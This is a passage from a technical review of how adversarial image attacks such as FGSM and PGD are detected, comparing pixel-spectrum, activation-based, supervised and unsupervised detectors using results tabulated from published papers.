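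A real detector does not have the clean original, so it can only compare an image's activations with typical ones. A stronger attack can therefore be harder or easier to detect from activations, depending on whether it moves them in among those of normal inputs or beyond them. Suppose the activations reduce to a position on a line, where clean cats cluster around 0, clean trucks cluster around 10, and the classifier changes its answer at 5. FGSM moves a cat to 6, which is 4 from the nearest cluster. If PGD moves the cat to 10, it looks like an ordinary truck and the detector misses it. If PGD moves it to 16, it is 6 from the nearest cluster and stands out more than the FGSM image.

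### A pixel-noise detector in practice

The nearest real equivalent of the first ideal detector uses the Fourier transform, which writes an image as a sum of waves, from broad and smooth to fine and rapid. Each coefficient's magnitude gives the strength of one wave, and its phase gives that wave's position. According to *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (2021), an attack's changes look randomly placed in the pixels but give strong, well-localised signals in the spectrum. The transform also preserves total squared size up to a constant (Parseval's theorem), so an FGSM change has three times the spectral energy of one whose pixel values are spread evenly within the same budget.

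In *SpectralDefense*, Harder, Pfreundt and colleagues (2021) attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier with a budget of 0.03 and kept only the images that fooled it. For each attack, they trained a separate logistic regression to distinguish the attacked images from their clean originals, using the magnitudes of the Fourier transform of each colour channel. The AUROC was 99.7% for FGSM, 97.8% for BIM and 97.9% for PGD. Using the phases instead gave 51.6% to 52.8%, barely better than chance. For BIM, the two middle quarters of the transform's output gave 98.0% and 98.5% on their own, while the outer quarters gave 53.8% and 59.0%.

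Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, ran the detector on more kinds of image. They trained a large classifier, WideResNet28-10, in the ordinary way on each dataset and drew 1,500 samples for each attack. They gave the detector either the spectrum of the image, which requires no access to the classifier, or the spectra of selected feature maps, the grids of activations inside the network.

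They report the share of attacked images that the detector missed and the F1 score, but not the false positive rate. F1 is 2*TP*/(2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*), where *TP* counts the attacked images caught, *FP* the clean images flagged and *FN* the attacked images missed. The miss rates in the table are consistent with tests on 300 attacked images. The false positive rates in the fourth column follow from the F1 scores if the tests also used 300 clean images. All the figures are for logistic regression.

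| Dataset | Attack | Missed, from pixels | False positives, from pixels (derived) | Missed, from feature maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 2.33% | 3.0% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 8.67% | 7.7% | 2.33% |
| ImageNet, 32 × 32 | FGSM | 15.33% | 15.7% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, 32 × 32 | PGD | 26.67% | 23.0% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | FGSM | 12.00% | 11.7% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | PGD | 25.00% | 23.3% | 0.33% |
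| ImageNet, 128 × 128 | FGSM | 10.00% | 11.0% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, 128 × 128 | PGD | 19.00% | 17.0% | 0.00% |

Working from pixels, the detector missed more attacks and raised more false alarms on PGD than on FGSM in every row, so a stricter threshold for one attack can't explain the gap. The gap is also in the direction the noise calculation predicts. BIM was about as hard to detect as PGD, and the detector missed 8.00% of BIM images on CIFAR-10 and 30.33% on the smallest ImageNet images.

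Lorenz and colleagues also tried a random forest, which combines many decision trees. On 32 × 32 ImageNet, it missed 0.33% of FGSM images and 11.67% of PGD images, but the same derivation gives false positive rates of about 21% and 36%. On CIFAR-10, it missed no images from either attack, with false positive rates of about 5% and 10%. PGD was still harder to detect than FGSM on both datasets, but on CIFAR-10 the difference appears only in the false positive rates.

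DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack, which both search for the smallest change that fools the classifier, were much harder to detect. On CIFAR-10, both fooled the classifier every time, but logistic regression on pixels missed 54.67% of the DeepFool images and 54.33% of the Carlini and Wagner images, no better than guessing. This supports the view that the pixel detector responds to the size of the change, regardless of its effect on the classifier.

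Both attacks also became easier to detect from pixels as images grew from 32 to 128 pixels across. On ImageNet, the detector still missed nearly twice as many PGD images as FGSM images. On photographs of celebrities that the classifier sorted by hair colour, the miss rates at 32 pixels were 23.67% for FGSM and 29.67% for PGD. At 128 pixels they were 2.00% and 1.33%, so the gap had disappeared. A gap between FGSM and PGD on CIFAR-10 is therefore a poor guide to the gap on full-size photographs. Larger images probably make detection easier because the average change per value stays the same while the number of values rises sixteenfold, which gives the detector a steadier estimate of the noise. Neighbouring pixels are also more alike in a larger version of the same photograph, so added noise stands out more.

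Feature maps gave a much stronger signal than pixels. Lorenz and colleagues argue that 8/255 is an unrealistically strong test, so they lowered the perturbation budget of AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that includes two PGD variants. On 32 × 32 ImageNet at 1/255, AutoAttack still fooled the classifier on 99.67% of images. Logistic regression on pixels missed 47.67% of them, which is close to chance. On feature maps it missed 12.33%, because the network had amplified a change too small for the detector to find in the pixels.

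These results don't test the second half of the thought experiment well, because on most datasets the feature-map detector caught almost everything, leaving too little room for a difference between FGSM and PGD to show. The exception was the celebrity photographs at 32 pixels, where the detector missed 13.33% of FGSM images and 20.00% of PGD images, so FGSM was easier to detect from activations too. However, the detector uses the spectra of several layers, and some of them may still contain the pixel noise.

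### What happens in the layers

Harder and colleagues found signs that the traces FGSM leaves are strongest near the input. They trained the Fourier detector on the feature maps of one layer at a time. For BIM, the AUROC rose from 97.5% at the first layers to 99.7% a few layers later, while for FGSM the highest scores came at earlier layers than for BIM.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) compares the layers more directly by counting active features in ResNet18, an image classifier, for clean and attacked images. The features come from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any one input. At the first layer, FGSM images activated 1.3 times as many features as clean ones, and PGD images 1.1 to 1.3 times as many. In the middle layers, the ratios for the two attacks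 were similar, reaching at most about 1.4. At the last of the four main blocks, the FGSM ratio fell to 1.02 while the PGD ratio rose to 2.8.

A detector that counted active features in the last block would therefore get almost no signal from FGSM and a strong one from PGD, as the displacement argument predicts for a network with strong curvature. The ratios alone don't give detection rates, which also depend on how much the count varies between clean images. They do suggest that PGD's images have unusual activations, like the cat at 16 in the example above, since an ordinary image of the wrong class would not activate nearly three times the normal number of features.

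The jump at a single block fits a broader pattern. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) compares each clean image with an attacked version and a harmlessly altered one, and measures how much each difference grows from one layer to the next. Across 12 pairs of dataset and model, the differences for attacked images grew beyond the levels seen under harmless changes much more often, and the largest single jump often accounted for most of the total. A detector that reads only one layer may therefore score very differently depending on whether that layer comes before or after the jump.

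Linear probes can show what a network's activations represent as an attack proceeds. Each probe is a simple classifier trained to recognise one concept, such as "yellow" or "sphere", from the activations of one layer. In a small exploratory experiment, researchers used about 2,600 photographs of fruit and vegetables to train probes on every layer of the image encoder of CLIP, a model that links pictures and text. They then altered a picture of a lemon with repeated FGSM steps until the classifier answered "tomato". In the last layer, the output of the oval probe fell over the steps and that of the sphere probe rose. The sphere probe's output did not change in the first or middle layer. When they turned a lemon into a banana, the yellow probe's output stayed constant, as expected, since both fruits are yellow.

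The researchers suggested flagging inputs whose early and late probes disagree. Their evidence comes from a handful of images, and the sphere probes were less accurate in early layers, so a flat reading there may only reflect a poor probe. The attack was also closer to BIM than to one-step FGSM. The ResNet18 feature counts give reason to doubt that the method would work as well on true FGSM images, because those images changed the last block so little.

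Some traces are left almost exclusively by iterative attacks. Zhou and Patel (2022), in *On Trace of PGD-Like Adversarial Attacks*, reasoned that an attack of many steps moves the image into a region where the network behaves more linearly. To test an input, their method applies six more BIM steps and computes the network's gradients at every stage. The gradients keep pointing in similar directions if the input was already produced by such an attack, and vary more if it is clean. They trained the detector on only 50 images and their BIM versions, and tested it on attacks with budgets from 2/255 to 16/255 without giving it the budget as input.

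| Classifier | BIM detected | FGSM detected | Random noise detected | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 30.9% | 3.4% | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 30.6% | 18.6% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| Swin Transformer, ImageNet | 49.1% | 27.1% | 10.2% | 2.0% |

PGD gave nearly the same results as BIM. On ResNet-18 the detector flagged FGSM images hardly more often than uniform random noise. Zhou and Patel attribute the difference to FGSM's single step, which does not search the budget well enough to reach the linear region, but part of it could come from training the detector only on BIM. The trace also needs a large budget. With the budget known, the detector caught no BIM images on ResNet-18 at 2/255 or 4/255, 32.3% at 8/255 and 79.2% at 16/255. The trace nearly vanished on a ResNet-50 trained to resist attacks, because that network is already close to linear around clean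 images.

Which attack is easier to detect can depend on the detector, even among detectors that read the network's activations. Harder and colleagues compared two older detectors of this kind. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an input's activations lie from the nearest class average, allowing for the normal spread. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how quickly an input gains neighbours as the search widens around its activations. On CIFAR-10, each detector scored almost the same on the two attacks. On CIFAR-100, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 96.3% on FGSM and 82.1% on PGD, while LID had 81.1% on FGSM and 86.9% on PGD. The classifier and the attacked images were the same for both detectors. FGSM fooled the classifier on only 76.2% of images, against 98.3% for PGD, so the FGSM test set left out many images that were hard to attack. That may have affected each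 detector's gap between the attacks, but it can't explain why the Mahalanobis detector did better on FGSM and LID did better on PGD.

### Identifying the attack from its residue

If FGSM and PGD leave different marks, a classifier should be able to tell which attack made an image. In an early test, *Adversarial Attack Attribution* (2021) found that a classifier could distinguish FGSM from DeepFool by their perturbations on CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits.

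In *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, Nicholson and Emanuele (2023) attacked photographs from ten ImageNet classes with FGSM, two forms of PGD and Square Attack at four budgets each, and with a patch attack that alters one region of the image. They kept only the successful images and trained a network to identify both the attack and the budget. There were 17 categories, so chance accuracy was about 6%. The network was 99.4% accurate when given the exact perturbation. When given only the attacked image, it was 54.8% accurate, and its accuracy varied widely between training runs.

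A defender never has the exact perturbation, so Nicholson and Emanuele estimated it. They compressed the attacked image as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, and subtracted the compressed version from the attacked image. A network trained on the difference was right 85.05% of the time, with more mistakes at smaller perturbation budgets. To check whether the network might be relying on the amount of noise alone, they plotted two measures of image quality for every attack and found no obvious clusters.

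FGSM is easy to identify from the exact perturbation, because a histogram of the changes has two spikes, one at each limit. PGD takes 250 small steps from a random start, which can leave values anywhere between the limits. In the finished image, the photograph's detail hides the histogram, but the JPEG residue recovers part of it.

Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues (2021), in *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples*, trained a network to reconstruct the clean image from the attacked one and used the difference between the two as an estimate of the perturbation. They tested clean images and five attacks, including PGD but not FGSM. On CIFAR-10, a classifier given only the image identified whether it was clean or which attack had produced it 57.5% of the time. Adding the estimated perturbation raised this to 94.2%, the same as adding the true perturbation. Accuracy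 rose most for clean images, from 12.0% to 100%, and for PGD it rose from 73.5% to 99.9%. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and larger images, accuracy was 85.5% with the estimated perturbation and 95.7% with the true one.

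## Detectors trained on examples of an attack

A supervised detector learns from pairs of clean images and their attacked versions. The two images in a pair differ only by what one attack added, so training rewards any rule that separates them, including a rule that works only for that attack. If every attacked image in the training set comes from FGSM at 8/255, nearly every pixel value has moved by exactly eight brightness levels, and a detector that looks for noise of that size will almost always be right. The same rule may fail on PGD images, which often contain less noise, and on FGSM images at 2/255.

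Testing on fresh images from the same attack can't expose this problem, because they carry the same noise as the training images. *NeuroTrace* therefore uses separate tests. One trains and tests a detector on a single attack. Another trains it on a mixture of attacks and tests it on each of them, but the paper warns that this does not measure performance on unseen attacks. Measuring that requires training on some attacks and testing on others.

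### Label leaking

Researchers first described this kind of shortcut in classifiers. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained the ImageNet classifier Inception v3 on a mixture of clean and FGSM images, all correctly labeled, to make it resist the attack. The trained classifier was more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones, correctly classifying 86.2% to 88.7% of FGSM images at budgets from 2 to 16 brightness levels, compared with 76.6% of clean test images.

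They called the effect label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute its gradient, so the change it makes depends on the label, and that change is simple and predictable enough for a network to learn to recognise. They counted a label as leaked if the classifier was right about the adversarial image made with the true label but wrong about one made without it.

In logistic regression, as shown earlier, FGSM changes each input feature by −ε*y* sign(*w<sub>i</sub>*), so it adds one fixed pattern to every image of one class and the negative of that pattern to every image of the other. A more flexible model that learned to recognize the pattern could infer the label from it alone. In a deep network the gradient differs from image to image, so the pattern is less uniform, but a single step still leaves regular structure in the perturbation.

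Two comparisons support this explanation. When Kurakin and his co-authors trained and tested with a one-step attack that aims for the least likely class without using the true label, accuracy was 77.3% on clean images and 72.0% to 73.4% on attacked ones. The effect also vanished with iterative attacks, presumably because their output is more varied. Training on the least-likely-class attack avoided the leak but did not make the network robust. At 8 levels, it classified 23.5% of BIM images correctly, compared with 26.4% for an ordinary network.

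Mądry and colleagues found the same overfitting at large budgets on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. They attribute it to the very restricted set of examples FGSM produces. The networks they trained on FGSM had no robustness to PGD. Researchers now call the sudden collapse in FGSM training described earlier catastrophic overfitting. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) explains the collapse as overfitting to a trigger, as in a backdoor attack, where a network learns to give a set answer whenever a particular pattern appears. One remedy listed in *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) removes label information during training, which suggests that leaked labels contribute to the collapse.

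A detector has an easier task than these classifiers because it only has to detect the pattern, without identifying which label produced it. A network trained on any attack regular enough to leak labels should therefore detect it easily, and a near-perfect score on that attack is weak evidence that the network would detect anything else.

### Training on FGSM and on BIM

In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues trained a detector on one attack and tested it on another. Their classifier was a 32-layer ResNet, a common type of image network, with 91.3% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. They trained the detector, a small network, on 45,000 images and their attacked versions. FGSM and BIM had budgets of 1 to 4 brightness levels, and BIM took ten steps of one level each. The scores are the detector's accuracy on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, so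 chance is 50%. These attacks were all detector-unaware, though the paper also introduced a detector-aware one.

When detectors were trained and tested on the same attack, their accuracy was above 80% for every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and above 90% for every attack that cut it below 10%. Detectors trained on BIM images also worked well on FGSM images, but not vice versa.

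BIM images may be more varied, leaving a detector trained on them fewer shortcuts to learn, but the experiment can't confirm this because the budgets probably differed too. Metzen and colleagues ran each attack at the smallest ε that pushed the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and FGSM, the weaker attack, probably needed a larger ε than BIM. The detector trained on BIM would then have learned from small changes and been tested on larger ones, which is easier regardless of the attack.

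They repeated the test with a different classifier, VGG16, on ten classes of ImageNet. The table gives each detector's accuracy and includes a version of BIM with an L2 budget and two versions of DeepFool.

| Trained on | FGSM | BIM | BIM, L2 | DeepFool, L2 | DeepFool, infinity norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| BIM | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| BIM, L2 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
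| DeepFool, L2 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| DeepFool, infinity norm | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.91 |

The detector trained on FGSM scored 0.84 on BIM, three points below the one trained on BIM. On FGSM, the detector trained on BIM scored one point below the one trained on FGSM. The test set had only 500 images and their attacked versions, so each figure has a standard error of about one point, and the asymmetry between FGSM and BIM is barely measurable. The differences between norms are much larger. On L2 BIM images, the detector trained on FGSM scored 0.66 and the one trained on L2 BIM scored 0.90.

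Metzen and colleagues concluded that transfer works best between similar attacks and from stronger attacks to weaker ones. Detectors trained on DeepFool, the strongest attack in the study, were an exception on CIFAR-10. They transferred poorly there, where they were attached to a deeper layer than the others, but did well on every attack in the ImageNet test. Zhou and Patel's detector was also an exception. It was trained on BIM images but caught very few FGSM images on CIFAR-10, probably because one-step attacks hardly leave the trace it detects. Transfer depends on whether both attacks produce the feature the detector has learned.

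### Training at one budget and testing at another

The other asymmetry in these experiments concerns the size of the change. Metzen and colleagues found that detectors trained at a small ε worked reasonably well on the same attack at a larger ε, but those trained at a larger ε did not work well at a smaller one. Gong, Wang and Ku (2017) found an extreme case in *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*. They trained a network to distinguish CIFAR-10 images from their FGSM versions at ε = 0.03, just under 8/255. It correctly identified 99.96% of clean images and 99.97% of FGSM images at that ε. It also detected every FGSM image at ε = 0.1 and 0.3, but only 0.3% at ε = 0.01.

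Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations with Saliency*, tested a detector that receives the image together with a map of how strongly each pixel affects the classifier's output. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for FGSM at budgets from 1 to 4, apparently in brightness levels. The paper modified FGSM to prevent label leaking, so leaked labels can't explain the pattern in the table.

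| Trained at | Tested at 1 | Tested at 2 | Tested at 3 | Tested at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 1 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| ε = 2 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| ε = 3 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| ε = 4 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

BIM gave the same pattern in a milder form. A detector trained on BIM at 4 scored 0.65 on BIM at 1.

Sterneck, Moitra and Panda (2021), in *Noise Sensitivity-Based Energy Efficient and Robust Adversary Detection in Neural Networks*, found the same one-way transfer with LeNet, a small digit-reading network, and with two larger networks on CIFAR-10. They attribute it to the threshold the detector learns for how much an attacked image disturbs the network's activations. Training on a strong attack makes this threshold high, so the detector classifies images that cause only a slight disturbance as clean. Training on a weak attack makes it low enough that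 stronger attacks easily exceed it.

Suppose a detector works like the noise-reading one in the last section, but each brightness level of ε raises its reading by two standard deviations. Training puts the threshold halfway between the average readings for clean and attacked images. The threshold is therefore one standard deviation above the clean average with training at ε = 1, and four above it with training at ε = 4.

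The detector trained at a budget of 4 catches only 2% of images attacked at a budget of 1, so its accuracy is 0.51 (Zhang and colleagues measured 0.58). The detector trained at a budget of 1 catches nearly all images attacked at 4, but it also flags 16% of clean images, so its accuracy is 0.92 (measured 0.91). When the training and test budgets match, accuracy is 0.84 at 1 (measured 0.89) and 1.00 at 4 (measured 1.00). These results are close to the measurements for a model with one invented number.

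Training a detector at a small ε can make it wrongly flag many clean images. If a detector is 91% accurate on a test set with equal numbers of clean and attacked images, and catches every attacked one, it flags 18% of the clean ones. Training can also fail if the changes to the images are too small. In the ImageNet test, Metzen and colleagues' detector for L2 BIM did no better than chance when they trained it at the smallest of three budgets, while the detector trained at the largest budget was 78% accurate on those same small changes.

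### A misplaced threshold or a missing feature

In the noise calculation, both detectors have an AUROC of 0.92 at a budget of 1 because they rank images in the same order and differ only in their thresholds. If only the threshold is wrong for an unfamiliar attack, accuracy should collapse while AUROC stays high. AUROC should fall as well if the detector has learned a feature that the new attack lacks.

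Sterneck and colleagues trained a detector on FGSM and tested it on a weak PGD attack. Its AUROC was 0.999, but its accuracy was 50.4% because it gave nearly every attacked image a probability below the usual threshold of 0.5. With a threshold of 0.001, it would have been more than 99% accurate. Setting the threshold from a false positive rate fixed in advance, instead of using 0.5, avoids this problem.

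The threshold explanation doesn't cover all of their results. On CIFAR-10, they trained detectors for the network ResNet18 on two strong PGD attacks and tested them on three weaker ones. The AUROC was exactly 0.500 in five of the six combinations and 0.632 in the other. Moving the threshold cannot fix a detector with an AUROC of 0.5. An exact 0.500 probably means that the detector gave clean and weakly attacked images the same score, which could happen if its internal units respond only to large disturbances.

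The strong attacks may also have been unrealistic, since they used ε = 8.0, compared with 0.125 for the weak ones. The weakest attack cut ResNet18's accuracy to 0.21%, so 0.125 cannot mean an eighth of a brightness level. If the pixel values ran from 0 to 1, an ε of 8.0 would exceed the whole range. Perfect scores on such images are unsurprising, and training on them teaches a detector little about subtle changes.

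*FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a more recent example of the gap between accuracy and AUROC. Its detector computes 51 statistics of the image itself, such as the share of its energy at each frequency, and passes them to a small classifier. The version that uses decision trees was 99.75% accurate on FGSM and 99.85% on PGD when training and test attacks matched. On attacks absent from training, its accuracy averaged 92.4% after training on FGSM and 94.7% after training on PGD, while its average AUROC stayed above 99% in both cases. Most of the loss in accuracy therefore comes from the threshold. The high AUROC also means that the new attacks disturb the same image statistics, so a detector built on them generalizes to some extent across the attacks tested.

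The usual remedy is to train on several attacks. Gong and colleagues found that a detector trained on FGSM failed on an attack that changes a few pixels by a lot, and that a detector trained on that attack failed on FGSM. Training on both gave over 99% accuracy on each. Kurakin and colleagues found that a classifier trained at a single ε resists only that ε, and recommended choosing ε at random for each training image. Neither remedy tests the detector on an attack the defender did not anticipate.

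### A 2026 detector trained only on PGD

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, tested transfer to new attacks more directly. They used models like CLIP, which score how well a picture matches a phrase. Such a model can classify a picture by comparing it with phrases like "a photo of a ship", and the attacks in this study try to change the classification. The detector instead compares the picture with 70 general phrases about broad categories such as animals, vehicles and food. It summarises the scores in 43 numbers, including how much the scores change when the picture is slightly shifted or blurred, and a small network turns those numbers into an anomaly score.

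They trained this network on PGD images and then tested it, without retraining, on four other attacks. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, PGD took 20 steps at ε = 0.04, about 10/255. On STL-10, it took 10 steps at ε = 0.03. The table gives averages over the three datasets and three models, alongside results for detectors trained on the attack being tested.

| Test attack | Average AUROC, trained on the same attack | Average AUROC, trained on PGD | Lowest AUROC, trained on PGD |
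|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM (PGD with momentum) | 97.8% | 95.0% | 92.4% |
| AutoAttack | 98.4% | 96.8% | 92.2% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 98.1% | 94.5% | 90.4% |
| Flow (warps the image) | 99.6% | 92.8% | 90.1% |

The detector's performance drops only a little on the attacks that most resemble PGD and drops most on Flow, which moves pixels around instead of changing their brightness. Even on Flow, the detector ranks an attacked image above a clean one more than nine times in ten, so it must have learned something beyond the pixel pattern that PGD leaves.

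However, two of the four attacks are closely related to PGD. MI-FGSM, despite its name, is a multi-step attack, and here it had the same budget, step size and number of steps as the PGD attack used in training. AutoAttack includes two PGD variants, and on Tiny ImageNet the researchers replaced it with a simple 20-step iterative attack. They did not test ordinary FGSM, train on a one-step attack and test on PGD, or change ε between training and testing. The experiments therefore did not test either of the asymmetries found in 2017.

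AUROC also doesn't show a detector's detection rate at the threshold used in practice. Vashagh and Razavi-Far do not give detection rates for unseen attacks, but they can be estimated by assuming, as before, that clean and attacked scores follow bell curves of equal width. For PGD, where the paper gives both figures, this method predicts a detection rate of 93% at a 5% false positive rate from an AUROC of 98.7%, close to the measured 92.85%. For the lowest Flow result, it gives a detection rate of about 57%.

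A simpler detection score is the model's confidence in its own answer, which requires no attacked images for training. It had a higher AUROC than the PGD-trained detector in 10 of the 36 combinations of dataset, model and unseen attack, eight of them on Tiny ImageNet. On STL-10 its AUROC was always lower, often by more than 20 points.

*Provable Adversarial Detection* gives results at a working threshold. Its detector was trained on images altered by a one-step fast gradient attack and by PGD, then tested against Carlini and Wagner's attack and three others. It caught 98% to 100% of the attacked images, with an overall accuracy of 93.5% to 97.5%. If half the test images were clean, it also flagged 5% to 12% of the clean ones. Two of the four rival detectors in the same test had accuracies between 45% and 60%, about what guessing would give.

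## Detectors fitted only to normal inputs

Detectors fitted only to clean images do not require a guess about the attack, as supervised detectors do, but their detection rate is unknown until someone tests them with an attack, and it can be worse than chance. The designer has to decide without attacked examples whether a high or a low reading counts as abnormal, and FGSM and PGD can push the same reading in opposite directions.

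### Distance from normal activations

To fit a Mahalanobis detector, the defender runs clean training images through the classifier and records the activations *f*(*x*) of one layer. Averaging them within each class *c* gives a centre μ<sub>c</sub>. The deviations from these centres, pooled over all classes, give a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each activation varies and which ones vary together. The anomaly score is the squared distance to the nearest centre, in units of normal variation:

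$$s(x) = \min_c\,(f(x)-\mu_c)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_c).$$

In a layer with only two activations, each with a variance of 1 and with a correlation of 0.9 between them on clean images, an input one unit above the centre on both activations scores 1.05. An input one unit above the centre on the first and one unit below on the second is equally far away in Euclidean distance but scores 20, because the two activations nearly always rise and fall together in clean images.

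Suppose the layer has 512 activations and clean images' activations follow a Gaussian distribution around their class centres. The scores of clean images then average 512, with a standard deviation of √(2 × 512) = 32. If an attack shifts the activations by *v* in a direction unrelated to the image's own deviation, the score rises on average by *v*ᵀΣ⁻¹*v*, so doubling the shift quadruples the rise. The rise disappears if the shift moves the activations close to the centre of another class.

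The detector should score FGSM and PGD inputs differently mainly where the loss is curved, because PGD then shifts the activations further. PGD also keeps increasing the loss after the classifier has changed its answer. Cross-entropy loss has no upper limit, so lowering the probability of the correct class from 0.01 to 0.0001 doubles the loss, from 4.6 to 9.2. A long PGD run can therefore move the activations well past those of normal images of the wrong class, like the cat at 16 in the earlier example, while FGSM is more likely to leave them between classes.

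### Predictions before and after simplifying the image

Feature squeezing compares the classifier's probabilities for an image, *p*(*x*), with those for a simplified copy:

$$s(x) = \|p(x) - p(x_{\text{squeezed}})\|_1 .$$

The score runs from 0, when the probabilities are identical, to 2, when the classifier is certain of a different class each time. If the defender uses several simplifications, the detector uses the largest score.

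One simplification that *Feature Squeezing* tests is storing each colour value in 4 bits, which leaves 16 possible values spaced 17 brightness levels apart. If an attack raises a value by 8 levels, the stored value jumps by 17 levels about 8 times in 17 and otherwise stays the same. Rounding therefore leaves the average change at 8 levels but adds random error, which should be enough to undo an attack that only just changed the answer. This fits the results on CIFAR-10, where 4-bit storage raised accuracy from 0% to 84% on images from Carlini and Wagner's minimal attack, but only from 15% to 21% on FGSM and from 8% to 29% on BIM.

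If simplifying the image undoes the attack, PGD images should score higher than FGSM images, because PGD makes the classifier more confident in the wrong answer. With two classes, if the classifier gives the wrong class probability *p* on the attacked image and the right class probability *q* on the squeezed copy, the score is 2(*p* + *q* − 1). If the simplification fails, the classifier is still sure of the wrong answer, and a PGD image can score lower than a clean one. For example, a clean image whose top probability falls from 0.95 to 0.90 scores 0.10, while a PGD image whose top probability falls from 0.999 to 0.99 scores 0.018.

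In the original experiments, the simplification often undid the iterative attack, BIM. On ImageNet, the classifier's average confidence was 64% on FGSM images and 99.7% on BIM images, and the detection threshold was 1.21. By the two-class formula, a typical FGSM image exceeds this threshold only if the classifier gives the right class a probability of at least 0.97 on the squeezed copy, compared with 0.61 for a typical BIM image. The detector caught 43% of successful FGSM images and 64% of successful BIM images on ImageNet, and 21% and 55% on CIFAR-10. However, FGSM had twice BIM's ε on both datasets, so these figures do not compare the attacks at the same ε.

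### PASA and its two signals

Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024), in *PASA*, did compare the attacks at equal budgets, with PGD taking 40 steps of ε/10. Their own detector, PASA, adds random noise to an image and measures how the classifier reacts. Prediction sensitivity is the total change in the logits, the raw class scores that the network turns into probabilities. Attribution sensitivity is the total change in a map of how much each pixel value contributed to the answer. The map comes from integrated gradients, which averages the gradient of the class score *F* along a straight line from a baseline image *u* to the image *x*:

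$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - u_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(u+\alpha(x-u)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

PASA was compared with feature squeezing and three other detectors. MagNet rebuilds the image with denoising networks trained on clean images and scores the reconstruction error. TWS compares the classifier's probabilities before and after adding noise. U-LOO measures how widely the attribution values spread across the image. The table gives the AUROC at a budget of 8/255, averaged over ten samples of 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked images.

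| Detector | CIFAR-10, ResNet: FGSM | PGD | CIFAR-10, VGG: FGSM | PGD | ImageNet, ResNet: FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| MagNet | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| TWS | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| U-LOO | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| PASA | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.97 |

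Feature squeezing fell well below chance on PGD for both ResNets, as expected when the simplification fails to undo the attack. PGD inputs tended to get lower anomaly scores than normal inputs, so the score does carry information about PGD, but in the wrong direction. A larger perturbation budget made this worse. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet at 32/255, feature squeezing scored 0.76 on FGSM and 0.13 on PGD.

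MagNet behaves more like the pixel-noise detector in the earlier thought experiment. At 16/255 on the same network, its AUROC was 0.83 on FGSM, 0.73 on PGD and 0.58 on BIM. Ranking the attacks by the size of the pixel changes Yin and colleagues measured gives the same order.

The detectors can rank differently by detection rate than by AUROC. With thresholds set for a 5% false positive rate, PASA caught 22.9% of FGSM images on the CIFAR-10 ResNet, and feature squeezing caught 33.1% despite its lower AUROC. PASA caught 25.2% of PGD images, and feature squeezing caught 1.8%.

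Bhusal and colleagues also tested each of PASA's signals separately. They conclude that, on CIFAR-10, prediction sensitivity works better against FGSM and attribution sensitivity works better against PGD and the other attacks. Their results support only part of this conclusion. The AUROCs below are again for a budget of 8/255.

| Classifier | FGSM, prediction | FGSM, attribution | PGD, prediction | PGD, attribution |
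|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.35 |

On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, attribution sensitivity was better than prediction sensitivity on FGSM and much better on PGD. On VGG, prediction sensitivity was better on both attacks at budgets of 16/255 and above. On ImageNet, attribution sensitivity was better on FGSM and prediction sensitivity was better on PGD. The two attacks clearly affect the signals differently, but which signal works better on each attack depends on the classifier and the dataset.

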